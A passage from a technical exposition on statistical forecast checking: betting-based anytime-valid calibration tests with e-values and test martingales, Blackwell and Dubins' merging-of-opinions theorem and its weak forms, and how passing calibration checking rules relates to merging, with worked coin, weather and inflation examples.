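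The checker can therefore look at the capital after every outcome and reject the forecaster as soon as the capital reaches 20, with a type I error of at most 5 per cent. A test that allows this is called anytime-valid. Each round's multiplier is an e-value, which is the payoff of a one-unit bet whose expected payoff is at most one if the hypothesis is true. The running product of the multipliers is a test martingale. At any time, one divided by the highest capital so far is a valid p-value.

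Suppose the forecaster keeps saying 0.7 but the true rate is 0.5. The multipliers 0.71 and 1.67 are then equally likely. Because they compound, we average their logarithms, which gives ½ ln(0.5/0.7) + ½ ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087 nats per round. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. Reaching 20 takes ln 20 = 3.00 nats, which is about 3.00/0.087, or 34 rounds.

Single runs vary widely around this figure. Counting the possible sequences shows that the capital reaches 20 by round 28 in about half of all runs, and by round 34 in 59 per cent. If 0.7 is correct, the chance that this sceptic ever reaches 20 is about 4 per cent, which is below the inequality's limit of 5 per cent because the capital usually jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice, and says that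 people often treat this overshoot as minor.

### What the guarantee requires

The argument does not assume that the outcomes are independent or that the process stays the same over time. The forecaster can say 0.7 today and 0.1 tomorrow, yesterday's rain can make today's more likely, and the sceptic can change *b* every day in response to anything that has happened. The proof uses only the expected multiplier of each round given the past, so the forecaster must make each report and the sceptic must choose each bet before the outcome.

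The result depends on what the sceptic knows. A forecaster who always states the base rate of rain is calibrated, but a sceptic with a weather radar would soon make money betting against them. The test checks whether the stated probability is correct given the information the sceptic uses to bet.

Betting satisfies Dawid's prequential principle, because the capital depends only on the reports, the outcomes and the bets, not on what the forecaster would have said if earlier days had gone differently. (The word "prequential" combines "predictive", or "probabilistic", with "sequential", according to Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*.) The test is also sound by the more usual standard. According to *Defensive forecasting*, if the reports are the conditional probabilities of some distribution over infinite sequences, then under that distribution the probability that the capital ever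 reaches *C* is at most 1/*C*.

Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid showed in 1993 that fixed-sample tests don't require independent events. Their test multiplies each error *y* − *p* by a weight *w* chosen before the outcome, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the square root of Σ *w*²*p*(1 − *p*). If every report is the correct probability given the past, then under mild conditions the distribution of this ratio approaches a standard normal as the record grows, almost regardless of how the events depend on one another. Spiegelhalter's Z is the case where *w* = 1 − 2*p*, so it also works for dependent events, provided the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next report. But the theorem covers only a single test on a large sample, so it doesn't apply to a checker who repeats the test every evening.

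### The choice of bet

Ville's inequality protects a correct forecaster against every betting strategy, but whether the sceptic catches a wrong forecaster depends on the strategy. The table shows the results for several true rates when the forecaster says 0.7.

| True rate | Nats per round, betting as if 0.5 | Rounds to reach 20 | Nats per round, betting at the true rate | Rounds to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
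| 0.50 | 0.087 | 34 | 0.087 | 34 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 | 1,224 | 0.023 | 133 |
| 0.65 | −0.040 | none expected | 0.006 | 518 |
| 0.80 | −0.167 | none expected | 0.026 | 116 |

The logarithm of the sceptic's capital is the forecaster's total logarithmic score minus the score of the sceptic's own probabilities. The sceptic therefore profits in the long run only by forecasting better on that score. For example, if the true rate is 0.65, a forecaster who reports 0.7 is wrong, but still scores better than a sceptic who bets using 0.5, so the sceptic loses money and the forecaster passes the test.

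A sceptic who is unsure which way the forecasts err can bet half the money as if the rate were 0.5 and half as if it were 0.8. The combined capital is still a martingale if the forecaster is correct. It reaches 20 times its starting value at the latest when one half has grown fortyfold. Needing fortyfold growth instead of twentyfold adds ln 2 = 0.69 nats to the required log growth, or about eight rounds if the true rate is 0.5.

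The sceptic can also use past rounds to decide how much to bet. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) does this with an algorithm by Cutkosky and Orabona that adjusts the stake after each round. If the bets pay in proportion to the forecast errors, and the average error over *n* rounds is *m*, the capital is at least exp(*nm*²/8 − ln *n*). The ln *n* term is there because the sceptic doesn't know the error in advance. Since *nm*² eventually outgrows ln *n*, the test is certain to reject the forecaster if the average error stays away from zero. This worst-case bound is loose. For reports of 0.7 and a true rate of 0.5, it guarantees a capital of 20 only after about 2,100 rounds. It also doesn't help if errors in opposite directions cancel, unless the sceptic bets differently on low and high reports.

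### The price in power

A betting test that allows stopping at any time needs more forecasts than a fixed-sample test, even if the sceptic knows the true rate. By the formula for a fixed sample, about 35 forecasts give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 0.5 behind reports of 0.7, while the betting test needs a little over 50. Henzi and Ziegel also found that the t-test generally had more power than their e-values. They expected this because their method assumes nothing about the process and allows stopping at any time.

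They also noticed that when the forecaster was only slightly wrong, a cruder choice of bet brought the capital to 20 within the sample more often than betting at the true probability did. Betting at the true probability makes the capital grow fastest on average over the long run, but it doesn't always give the best chance of reaching a given level by a given date.

Betting does not itself cause the loss of power. Ville also proved that an event has a probability below 1/20 exactly when some betting strategy turns one unit into more than 20 every time the event happens. The earlier rule for ten forecasts of 70 per cent rejects if four or fewer of the events happen, and has a type I error of 4.7 per cent. A sceptic who stakes the whole unit on a rejection ends with 21 units if the rule rejects and nothing if it doesn't. Until then, the value of the stake rises and falls with the chance of a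 rejection. After the first forecast it is worth 2.1 units if the event didn't happen and 0.53 if it did. This strategy has exactly the same power as the fixed-sample test, but if the rule doesn't reject, the sceptic is bankrupt after ten rounds and cannot go on to an eleventh.

A checker with a firm maximum sample size may prefer a method that tracks the decision a fixed-sample test will reach at its planned end. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) proposes this method because, according to the paper, the usual betting tests often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed.

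### Betting on whole distributions

Weather services and central banks often forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, as a probability distribution. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, have the sceptic bet on where in that distribution the outcome will fall. If the forecast gave a 30 per cent chance of a temperature below the one that occurred, the outcome's position is 0.3. Forecasts are calibrated in this sense if the positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. The positions pile up at one end if the forecasts are biased, at both ends if the distributions are too narrow, and in the middle if the distributions are too wide.

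The sceptic fits a probability curve to the past positions and bets that the next one will follow it. The multiplier is the height of the curve at the new position. It averages 1 if the positions are evenly spread, so the bet is fair. Arnold and colleagues use either beta distributions or a more flexible smoothed curve. Beta distributions can lean to one side, or bulge or dip in the middle. They place no bets in the first ten rounds. After that, they hold back a small part of the capital from each bet, because a single multiplier of zero would otherwise end the test.

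In simulations with 360 forecasts, these bets were better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard fixed-sample test of whether values are evenly spread, at detecting distributions of the wrong width, but worse at detecting bias. These results assume that the checker rejects the forecasts when the capital first crosses 20. A checker who used only the capital on the last day had less power than the fixed-sample tests.

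The sceptic's capital on the last day can mislead, as it did with the wind forecasts for Schwerin, one of 22 German weather stations in the study. The capital stood above ten million at the end of 2011, but almost nothing was left by early 2014. The forecasts were biased throughout the period. The direction of the bias changed at the end of 2011, and the sceptic, who had learned the old bias, lost the winnings. The two errors cancelled in the overall record, so the positions of all the outcomes from 2009 to early 2014 look nearly even. A rejection in 2011 remains valid. The capital later fell because the bet stopped working, not because the forecasts improved. Finding the date of a change is a separate problem with its own tests.

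### Forecasts that overlap

In these tests, the sceptic sees each outcome before placing the next bet. With daily forecasts for three days ahead, the forecaster issues two more before the first outcome arrives, so multiplying the e-values no longer guarantees a valid test.

As an extreme example, suppose six events always happen together or not at all, with a probability of 70 per cent, and the forecaster correctly says 0.7 for each before any of the outcomes is known. A sceptic who bets as if the probability were 0.5 wins all six bets 30 per cent of the time. The product of the multipliers is then 1.67 to the sixth power, or about 21, and the checker rejects a correct forecaster. Each report was right when the forecaster made it, but once the first outcome is known, 0.7 is no longer the right probability for the others. Twenty questions about one election, all answered on the same morning,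 cause the same problem. The checker can average the multipliers within such a cluster instead of multiplying them, because an average of e-values is an e-value however strongly the outcomes depend on one another.

When every forecast looks *h* steps ahead, Henzi and Ziegel divide the capital equally among *h* accounts, as do Arnold and colleagues. With a horizon of three days, one account bets on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, another on days 2, 5, 8, and the last on days 3, 6, 9. Each account then settles one bet before placing the next, and the total has an expected value of at most one on any date fixed in advance.

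Stopping early is still a problem because some accounts may have open bets that recent news suggests will lose. A checker who stops then and counts the money at its old value gains an unfair advantage. One solution is to wait until the open bets have settled. Another, from Henzi and Ziegel, is to assume the worst about them, which can greatly reduce the test's power. Arnold and colleagues instead average the highest values that the accounts have reached so far, and raise the threshold by a factor of *e* × ln *h*, where *e* is 2.718 and *h* is the forecast horizon in steps. For a test at the 1 per cent level, the threshold rises from 100 to 299 at a horizon of three steps and to 675 at twelve. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses the same factor for forecasts of several quantities at once.

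Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied this rule to inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They ran nine models at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, re-estimated them every month on the data up to that date, and compared the bets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole sample. The table gives four of their results. A Bayesian vector autoregression predicts several economic series jointly from their recent values, a dynamic factor model condenses many series into a few common factors, and a distributional random forest is a machine-learning method.

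| Forecasts | Horizon | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Highest capital | Threshold at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Bayesian vector autoregression (Minnesota version) | 1 month | 0.381 | 1.9 × 10²² | 100 |
| Euro area, dynamic factor model | 1 month | 0.815 | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 100 |
| Euro area, distributional random forest | 1 month | 0.004 | 113 | 100 |
| US, no change from current inflation | 12 months | 0.003 | 40 | 675 |

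The capital bet against the American vector autoregressions rose steeply during the financial crisis of 2008–2009. The capital bet against the European factor model stayed near 1 for most of the period and rose sharply in late 2022, when inflation moved far more than the forecasts had allowed for. The fixed-sample test missed both episodes because years of adequate forecasts diluted them. In the last row, the betting test misses the problem instead. Its twelve accounts share fewer than 470 forecasts, so each gets fewer than 40 bets, and the threshold is nearly seven times as high.

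Some of the advantage over the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may come from the kind of bet rather than from tracking the capital over time. The forecasts in the first two rows failed mainly because they were too narrow in a crisis, and in the earlier simulations the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was weak at detecting forecasts of the wrong width. Nine models, three regions and four horizons make 108 tests, so one false rejection at the 1 per cent level would not be surprising, but a capital of 10²² is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

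Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models, including the no-change forecast, were surprisingly well calibrated across many regions and horizons. Their one-month-ahead figures do not fit this conclusion very well. The capital from betting against the no-change forecast peaked at about 1,900 for the United States and 1,200 for the euro area, and both are clear rejections of calibration.

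## Blackwell and Dubins' theorem on the merging of opinions

The tests so far compare one forecaster's probabilities with the outcomes. In 1962, the American mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins instead compared two forecasters who start with different probabilities, watch the same sequence of outcomes and update by conditional probability. They proved that if the two forecasters agree at the start about which events are possible, they will come to agree about the probabilities of all future events.

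### What the theorem states

Suppose Pat's opinion is a distribution P over infinite sequences of outcomes, and Quinn's is a distribution Q. After *n* outcomes, each has a conditional probability for every event in the rest of the sequence, including events that no finite record can settle. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap over all these events:

*d*ₙ = sup |P(E | first *n* outcomes) − Q(E | first *n* outcomes)|.

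The distance is 0 if Pat and Quinn agree about everything, and 1 if one of them is certain of something that the other considers impossible.

The theorem makes two assumptions. P and Q must be countably additive, which means that the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Q must also be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Under these assumptions, *d*ₙ converges to zero with Q-probability one ("Q-almost surely"). *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) explains that the original version also requires suitable conditional distributions to exist, but they always do for yes-or-no outcomes.

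The theorem assumes absolute continuity in only one direction. Suppose Pat thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, while Quinn is sure that it is fair. Quinn is certain that a tail will eventually come up. When it does, Pat drops the two-headed hypothesis and the two agree exactly. But Pat thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the coin will land heads forever. In that case, Pat's probability of another head approaches 1 and Quinn's stays at one half. So Quinn is certain that they will agree, while Pat thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they never will. For both to be certain of agreement, each distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

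### Why the opinions converge

The usual proof uses the likelihood ratio *Z*ₙ, which is the probability that Q gave to the first *n* outcomes divided by the probability that P gave to them. This is also the capital of a sceptic who bets against Pat using Quinn's probabilities. If P is correct, *Z*ₙ is therefore a martingale that never goes below zero, so it converges to some limit *Z*.

Absolute continuity ensures that the Q-probability of any event is the integral of *Z* over that event under P, and that *Z*ₙ is Pat's expectation of *Z* after *n* outcomes. Quinn is therefore certain that the limit of *Z*ₙ is above zero. In the two-headed coin example, the ratio jumps to 2 at the first tail and stays there. During an endless run of heads, which Quinn rules out, it falls towards zero.

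The lecture on the theorem by the economics teaching project QuantEcon, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, derives an exact formula for the distance:

*d*ₙ = E_P[ |*Z* − *Z*ₙ| given the first *n* outcomes ] / (2*Z*ₙ).

The numerator is how far Pat expects the ratio still to move. So whenever the two opinions disagree about the future, Pat expects future data to favour one of them over the other, and once the ratio has settled, Pat expects little further movement. However, the ratio may be close to its limit on the actual sequence and yet be enormous on a few unlikely continuations, which would keep the expected movement large. The proof therefore caps *Z* at some high level, shows that the expected movement of the capped part vanishes, and then raises the cap.

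Agreement does not always increase steadily. In an example with five possible histories, QuantEcon finds that the first observation raises the average distance from 0.200 to 0.233, even when Quinn's probabilities are the right ones to average with.

Miller and Sanchirico prefer a proof by betting because they find the usual one unintuitive. Suppose Pat thinks each outcome is 1 with probability 0.5, and Quinn thinks the probability is 0.6. They agree that Quinn will pay Pat 11 units whenever the outcome is 0, and Pat will pay Quinn 9 whenever it is 1. Each expects to win one unit per round. By the law of large numbers, each is also certain of averaging that gain in the long run. The event "Quinn wins in the long run" therefore has probability one under Quinn's distribution Q and zero under Pat's distribution P, so Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P.

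Their general proof uses the same argument for any two opinions that keep disagreeing. Whenever the two probabilities for some event differ by more than a fixed amount ε, Pat and Quinn can make a bet that both expect to win, with payments of at most 2/ε. If such disagreements recur forever, Pat and Quinn keep betting and end up certain of opposite results, which absolute continuity rules out. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, bases a whole version of the theorem on betting, in which either the two forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited.

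### Consensus and accuracy

In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) describe two readings of the theorem. In one, P and Q are the opinions of two people, as above, and the theorem explains how evidence produces consensus. According to the survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the condition for consensus is that the two people agree about which events have probability zero.

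Neither person has to be right. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the conclusion on this reading is a belief, because Quinn is certain in advance that the two forecasts will converge. Whether they do depends on whether the actual sequence is one that Quinn considers possible.

Alternatively, Q can be the data-generating process and P the opinion of someone who learns from the data. The theorem then guarantees that the learner's probabilities become accurate for every future event, however distant. One would like to have this guarantee for a forecasting system. But absolute continuity is now an assumption about how the learner's opinion relates to the data-generating process, and two people can't establish it by showing that their opinions agree.

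### A coin with an unknown bias

In QuantEcon's main example, two people believe that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The sceptic's initial probability of heads is 1/9 and the optimist's is 8/9. Both give some probability to every range of biases, and each opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. After 600 simulated tosses with a true bias of 0.65, their forecasts for the next toss were about one percentage point apart.

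The total variation distance fell much more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. It stays large because it covers events such as "the long-run frequency of heads is above 64 per cent", and a slight difference of opinion about the bias can greatly change the probability of such an event. For a coin like this one, the distance shrinks roughly as 5.85/√*n*, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses. QuantEcon also ran 80 simulations with the coin's bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, and the average distance after 2,000 tosses was still 0.30.

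The theorem does not apply to the run with a bias of 0.65, because both people gave probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. They still come to agree with each other for other reasons, but neither person's probabilities merge with the coin's true probabilities.

The simplest case is a learner with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, under which every interval of biases has a probability equal to its length. Suppose the true bias is 0.3. The event "the limiting frequency of heads is 0.3" has probability one under the true process, but the learner gives it probability zero because a single point has no length. The learner still gives it zero after any number of tosses, so the total variation distance between the learner's distribution over all future tosses and the true one is always 1.

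Yet the learner does learn to predict the next toss. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same rule as in Dawid's example of rainy days. With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses this is 0.3004, and it converges to 0.3 as the tosses accumulate. *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2013) uses the same example to show that an agent can learn to predict the near future well without ever learning to predict the long run.

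This is why the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer introduced weak merging, which requires the probabilities to converge only for the next outcome or for a fixed number of coming outcomes. In *Weak and strong merging of opinions* (1992), they wanted to know when the players in a repeated game learn to predict one another. According to Noguchi (2015), later work has mainly studied weak merging, because weak merging is enough for players to learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is not enough for someone who wants the probability that something will ever happen, but Al-Najjar and Shmaya consider it enough for most decision-makers, who discount the future or care about a limited number of periods.

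### A limit on the learner's total error

Merging and weak merging describe how good the forecasts are in the limit, not after a given number of outcomes. We can say more if the learner's prior contains a grain of truth, which means that P = *w*Q + (1 − *w*)R for some positive weight *w* and some other distribution R. The learner then gives every finite record at least *w* times its true probability, so the likelihood ratio *Z*ₙ never exceeds 1/*w*.

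The error of a single forecast can be measured by its relative entropy. If the correct probability is *q* and the learner states *p*, this is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

which is the amount by which the learner's expected logarithmic score is worse than the best attainable one. The logarithm of *Z*ₙ is a sum with one term for each outcome, and the expected value of each term, given the past, is the relative entropy of that forecast. Since ln *Z*ₙ never exceeds ln(1/*w*), the expected relative entropies of all the learner's next-step forecasts, added together, come to at most ln(1/*w*), however long the sequence.

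Suppose the learner gave the truth a weight of only 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Then the limit on the total expected error, ln(1/*w*), is 20 ln 2, or about 13.86 nats. Each forecast that is off by more than about seven percentage points adds at least 0.01 nats to the total, so the learner can expect to make at most 1,386 such forecasts, even if the sequence never ends.

We can't tell from the argument when those steps will occur. Suppose the true coin is always fair, and R is a coin that is fair for the first million tosses and then lands heads 90 per cent of the time. For a million tosses the two hypotheses make identical forecasts, so the learner's forecasts are perfect and its weights do not change. On the next toss, the learner forecasts heads with a probability of almost 0.9. Each such mistake adds about 0.51 nats to the learner's expected loss, and it takes about 27 tosses for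 the evidence to make up for the fair coin's low initial weight. A checker who stopped at a million tosses would have found nothing wrong, and the same example works with a billion tosses instead.

The theorem requires less than a grain of truth. QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist merge even though neither opinion contains a grain of the other. Neither does because the likelihood ratio can grow without limit when the coin almost never lands heads. The learner with the uniform prior has no grain of truth for a coin of bias 0.3, so its total error has no upper limit. But the total grows slowly, to about 2.8 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.3 nats after a million, so the average error per toss is tiny.

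Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), turn this observation into a general condition. A prior that is spread closely enough around the true process, even if it gives that process itself zero probability, leads to accurate forecasts in all but a vanishing share of periods. Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove a similar result for stationary processes, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. In most periods, a Bayesian learner's next-step forecasts become close to those of someone who knows all the long-run frequencies. They also give an example in which "in most periods" can't be strengthened to "in every period from some point on".

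### Where agreement fails

Opinions most clearly fail to merge when two people are each certain of a different theory. If Pat is sure that a coin's bias is 0.30 and Quinn is sure that it is 0.75, no number of tosses will change either one's mind. Their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.45 apart, and the total variation distance between their distributions stays at 1. Statisticians call such distributions mutually singular, because each gives probability one to a set of sequences to which the other gives probability zero.

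Distributions can be mutually singular even if the forecasts for the next outcome converge. Suppose Pat and Quinn forecast a series of independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. Pat expects every measurement to have a mean of 0, and Quinn expects measurement *m* to have a mean of 2/√*m*. The gap between these means shrinks to 0, so the two merge weakly. But the squares of the gaps are 4, 4/2, 4/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, and by a theorem that Kakutani proved in 1948, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1. If Quinn instead expects a mean of 2/*m*, the squares have a finite sum and the two merge fully. For independent measurements of this kind, Kakutani's theorem implies that the distance either stays at 1 or tends to 0.

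The theorem also depends on countable additivity, though this matters mostly to theorists. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, a standard foundation for subjective probability, allow opinions that are only finitely additive, in which probabilities need not add up over an infinite list of events. For such opinions, the probabilities of all finite records may not determine the probabilities of events in the infinite future. Two of them, Q and R, can therefore agree about every finite record and still disagree about some infinite event. If P is an even mixture of Q and R, it has a grain of truth whichever of them is correct, but it never merges with either, because no data can shift its weight from one to the other. Pomatto and colleagues prove that an opinion merges with every opinion compatible with it exactly when it is not a mixture of this kind. They show that this property also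 affects whether a test can expose a forecaster who knows nothing. The failure to merge does not matter to anyone who forecasts only the next outcome, since P, Q and R always agree about it.

Misspecification is a more practical worry. Suppose a learner is sure that a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.6, and it is really 0.3. Data favour the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy from the truth, which is 0.028 nats per toss for 0.2 and 0.184 for 0.6. After 100 tosses, the learner will typically favour 0.2 by odds of several million to one. Its forecasts then stay at 0.2, and its confidence in the wrong theory keeps rising. A second learner with the same two hypotheses but different initial weights will also arrive at 0.2, so the two will agree on the wrong value. A calibration test would find the error easily, because events forecast at 20 per cent would happen 30 per cent of the time.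 QuantEcon also cites a 1986 result by Diaconis and Freedman that, in models with infinitely many parameters, a learner can fail to find the truth even if its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it.

People can also agree completely about the data and disagree about what the data mean. Suppose a sensor in a river prints 1 or 0 every day. If the sensor is wired correctly, it prints 1 on 60 per cent of days if the river is polluted and on 40 per cent if it is clean. If it is wired backwards, the figures are reversed. At first, Pat and Quinn both think the river is as likely to be polluted as clean, but Pat is 90 per cent sure that the wiring is correct and Quinn only 20 per cent. After several years in which the sensor has printed 1 on 60 per cent of days, Pat's probability that the river is polluted is 0.9 and Quinn's is 0.2.

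Pat and Quinn began in full agreement about the river and came to disagree after seeing the same data. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem still holds, since they had identical probabilities for every sequence of readings from the first day. The theorem covers only what they will observe, and they will never observe the state of the river directly. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz study this kind of disagreement in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*.

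### What absolute continuity would require of a trained model

A trained model, like any complete forecasting rule, determines a distribution P, so the theorem applies to it even if nobody designed it to be Bayesian. If the process it is used to forecast is absolutely continuous with respect to P, the model's probabilities will become accurate.

This requirement is stronger than it may seem. When there are finitely many possibilities, an open-minded person can give each of them some probability. But there are uncountably many infinite sequences, and any distribution must give most individual sequences probability zero. Miller and Sanchirico point out that the uniform distribution over binary sequences, which sounds like the most open-minded choice, gives probability one to the long-run frequency of ones being exactly one half. They also suggest imagining each opinion as a tree with a probability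 attached to every branch. If someone filled in two such trees at random, there would be no reason to expect the numbers to become similar further out. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, they argue that even weak merging is the exception among pairs of opinions, and they object to economists who present the assumptions behind it as minor technical conditions.

A language model easily meets part of the requirement. The formula that turns its internal scores into token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every finite text has a positive probability. QuantEcon calls this local absolute continuity, which is weaker than the theorem requires. For yes-or-no events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the sum of the model's squared errors must also be finite, as in the example of the measurements. A model whose probabilities are always off by a tenth of a percentage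 point fails this condition, although an error that small would matter to few users.

Other failures to merge would matter to users. Suppose a model can use only the last 100 outcomes and forecasts a coin of bias 0.3 by the rule (*k* + 1)/102, where *k* is the number of heads among those 100. Its forecasts keep fluctuating by about 4.5 percentage points however long the sequence runs, so it doesn't merge with the coin even weakly. Better training also can't produce a program that learns every process. For any program that states probabilities for yes-or-no events, one can define a process that always produces the outcome the program rates less likely. The program then gives a probability of at most one half to each outcome that occurs, although the sequence is completely determined.

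No finite record can verify absolute continuity. Suppose one process draws every outcome from the model's distribution P. Another does the same for the first *n* outcomes, then always produces the outcome to which the model gives the lower probability. The model's probabilities are exactly right for the first process, but the second produces a sequence to which P gives probability zero, so absolute continuity fails. Both processes give every record of *n* outcomes the same probability. Any test of *n* outcomes that passes the model 95 per cent of the time under the first process therefore does so under the second, however large *n* is.

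## Why passing every calibration test amounts to merging with the truth

A forecaster merges with the true process if its probabilities approach the correct ones. Nobody can observe the correct probabilities, but a calibration test needs only forecasts and outcomes. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, proved an equivalence between notions of merging and notions of calibration. A forecaster that passes every calibration test of a suitable kind must therefore have learned to predict the process, though there are far more such tests than anyone can run.

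### Checking rules

Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever and a forecaster always says 0.5. Half the events happen, so the forecaster is calibrated. But a checker who examines only the odd-numbered steps finds that none of the events happened. If the outcomes instead repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, the forecaster passes on both the odd steps and the even steps, because half the events happen on each. The checker then needs another selection, such as the steps that follow two 0s in a row, where the event always happens.

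A checking rule determines, before each outcome, whether that step counts. Foster and Vohra distinguish rules that use only past outcomes from rules that also require the current forecast to lie in some interval, such as 0.6 to 0.7. An ordinary binned test uses only the forecast interval. No rule may depend on the current step's outcome, since a rule that included only dry days would make any forecast of rain look too high.

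Dawid gives a case where the choice of rule matters. The forecaster described earlier gives (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the probability of rain after *r* rainy days out of *n*. If it rains on 80 per cent of the days after a rainy day and 20 per cent of the days after a dry one, it rains on half of all days in the long run, so the forecasts settle near 0.5 and are calibrated overall. But if a rule selects only the days after rain, the forecasts for those days are still near 0.5, although it rains on 80 per cent of them. Dawid points out that the overall test is a poor check on this forecaster, who passes it whenever the frequency of rain has a limit.

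### Why the two are equivalent

Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster with the correct probabilities passes every checking rule. If *q* is the correct probability of each event given the past, and a rule selects infinitely many steps, then the average of *y* − *q* over the selected steps tends to zero with probability one.

His proof divides the error on the *n*th selected step by *n* and adds up the results. Each error has an expected value of zero given the past and a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. The sum is a martingale with bounded variance, so it converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors tends to zero.

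If a forecaster states *p* when the correct probability is *q*, its error *y* − *p* equals (*y* − *q*) + (*q* − *p*). By Dawid's theorem, the average of the first part tends to zero over any selection, so in the long run the test measures the average of *q* − *p* over the selected steps. If *p* approaches *q*, this average also tends to zero, and the forecaster passes the test for every selection rule.

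Suppose instead that *p* does not approach *q*. For example, suppose *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.1 infinitely often. A checking rule can select exactly those steps, because *p* and *q* both depend only on the past. On those steps, the events happen at least ten percentage points less often than the forecaster says, so the forecaster fails. Passing every checking rule is therefore equivalent to weak merging for the next outcome.

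Other families of tests match other kinds of merging.

| What the forecaster passes | What its probabilities do |
|---|---|
| Every checking rule, with the selected errors added up and divided by the number of all steps | Become correct for the next outcome, except on a vanishing share of steps |
| Every checking rule, with the selected errors divided by the number of selected steps | Become correct for the next outcome on every late step (weak merging) |
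| Every test that rejects if some event happens to which the forecaster gave probability zero | Become correct for all future events at once (merging) |

Under the first kind of test, no forecaster can fail on a rule that selects only steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because those steps make up a share of the record that shrinks toward zero. Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe the 1999 theorem in terms of this weaker convergence, which they call "weak merging". They use "merging" for convergence on every late step, so their terms don't match the ones in the table. They also show that a user who acts on such forecasts gets almost the best average payoff available, provided the user's payoffs add up over a long enough period.

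The last row follows from Blackwell and Dubins' theorem and its converse. Pomatto and colleagues prove that a forecaster who gives every finite record a positive probability can merge with the true process only if the process is absolutely continuous with respect to the forecaster's distribution. This condition is equivalent to passing every test in the last row. The learner with a uniform prior passes every checking rule for a coin of bias 0.3 but fails one of these tests, because it gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.3.

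### How many rules a checker can afford

The rule that exposes a wrong forecaster depends on *q*, which the checker doesn't know. Trying every rule wouldn't work either, because in any finite record one rule selects exactly the steps on which the event happened. Every forecaster who gave those steps probabilities below 1 fails that test, even if those probabilities were correct. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, which concerns a rule fixed in advance.

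A checker can fix *m* rules in advance and ask that each rule's average error be accurate to within 0.05. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how far a sum of fair bets can stray, shows that all *m* averages are this accurate with probability at least 95 per cent if each rule selects

*n* = ln(2*m*/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

cases. For one rule this is about 740, for a thousand rules about 2,120, and for a million about 3,500. The usual normal approximation gives only about 385 for one rule, but the larger number holds exactly and however strongly the outcomes depend on one another, provided the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

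So a checker can add many rules with little extra data, as long as each rule selects enough cases. A rule that selects one day in a hundred needs 212,000 days to supply its 2,120 cases. A separate rule for every pattern of the last ten outcomes means 1,024 rules, and even if all the patterns are equally common, the record must contain about 2.2 million outcomes. A record of *n* steps has 2ⁿ possible selections. To test them all, by the formula, each would have to select about 139*n* cases, which is 139 times as many as the record contains.

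Theorists sometimes consider all the rules that a computer program could carry out, which are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* constructs a forecasting scheme that passes any given countable collection of rules on every possible sequence, and *Any Inspection is Manipulable* reaches a similar result. Passing such a collection therefore can't show that the forecaster knew anything about the process at the start. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) likewise distinguishes whether an uninformed forecaster can look as good as an informed one from whether its forecasts can come close to the informed ones, and shows that the answers may differ.

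### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Computer scientists apply the same idea to cases from a fixed population. A predictor is multicalibrated for a list of possibly overlapping groups if it is approximately calibrated within each group. Suppose a hospital program gives every patient a 20 per cent risk of a complication, and 20 per cent of patients have it. If the rate is 30 per cent among the older half of patients and 10 per cent among the younger half, the program is not multicalibrated for any list that includes either half.

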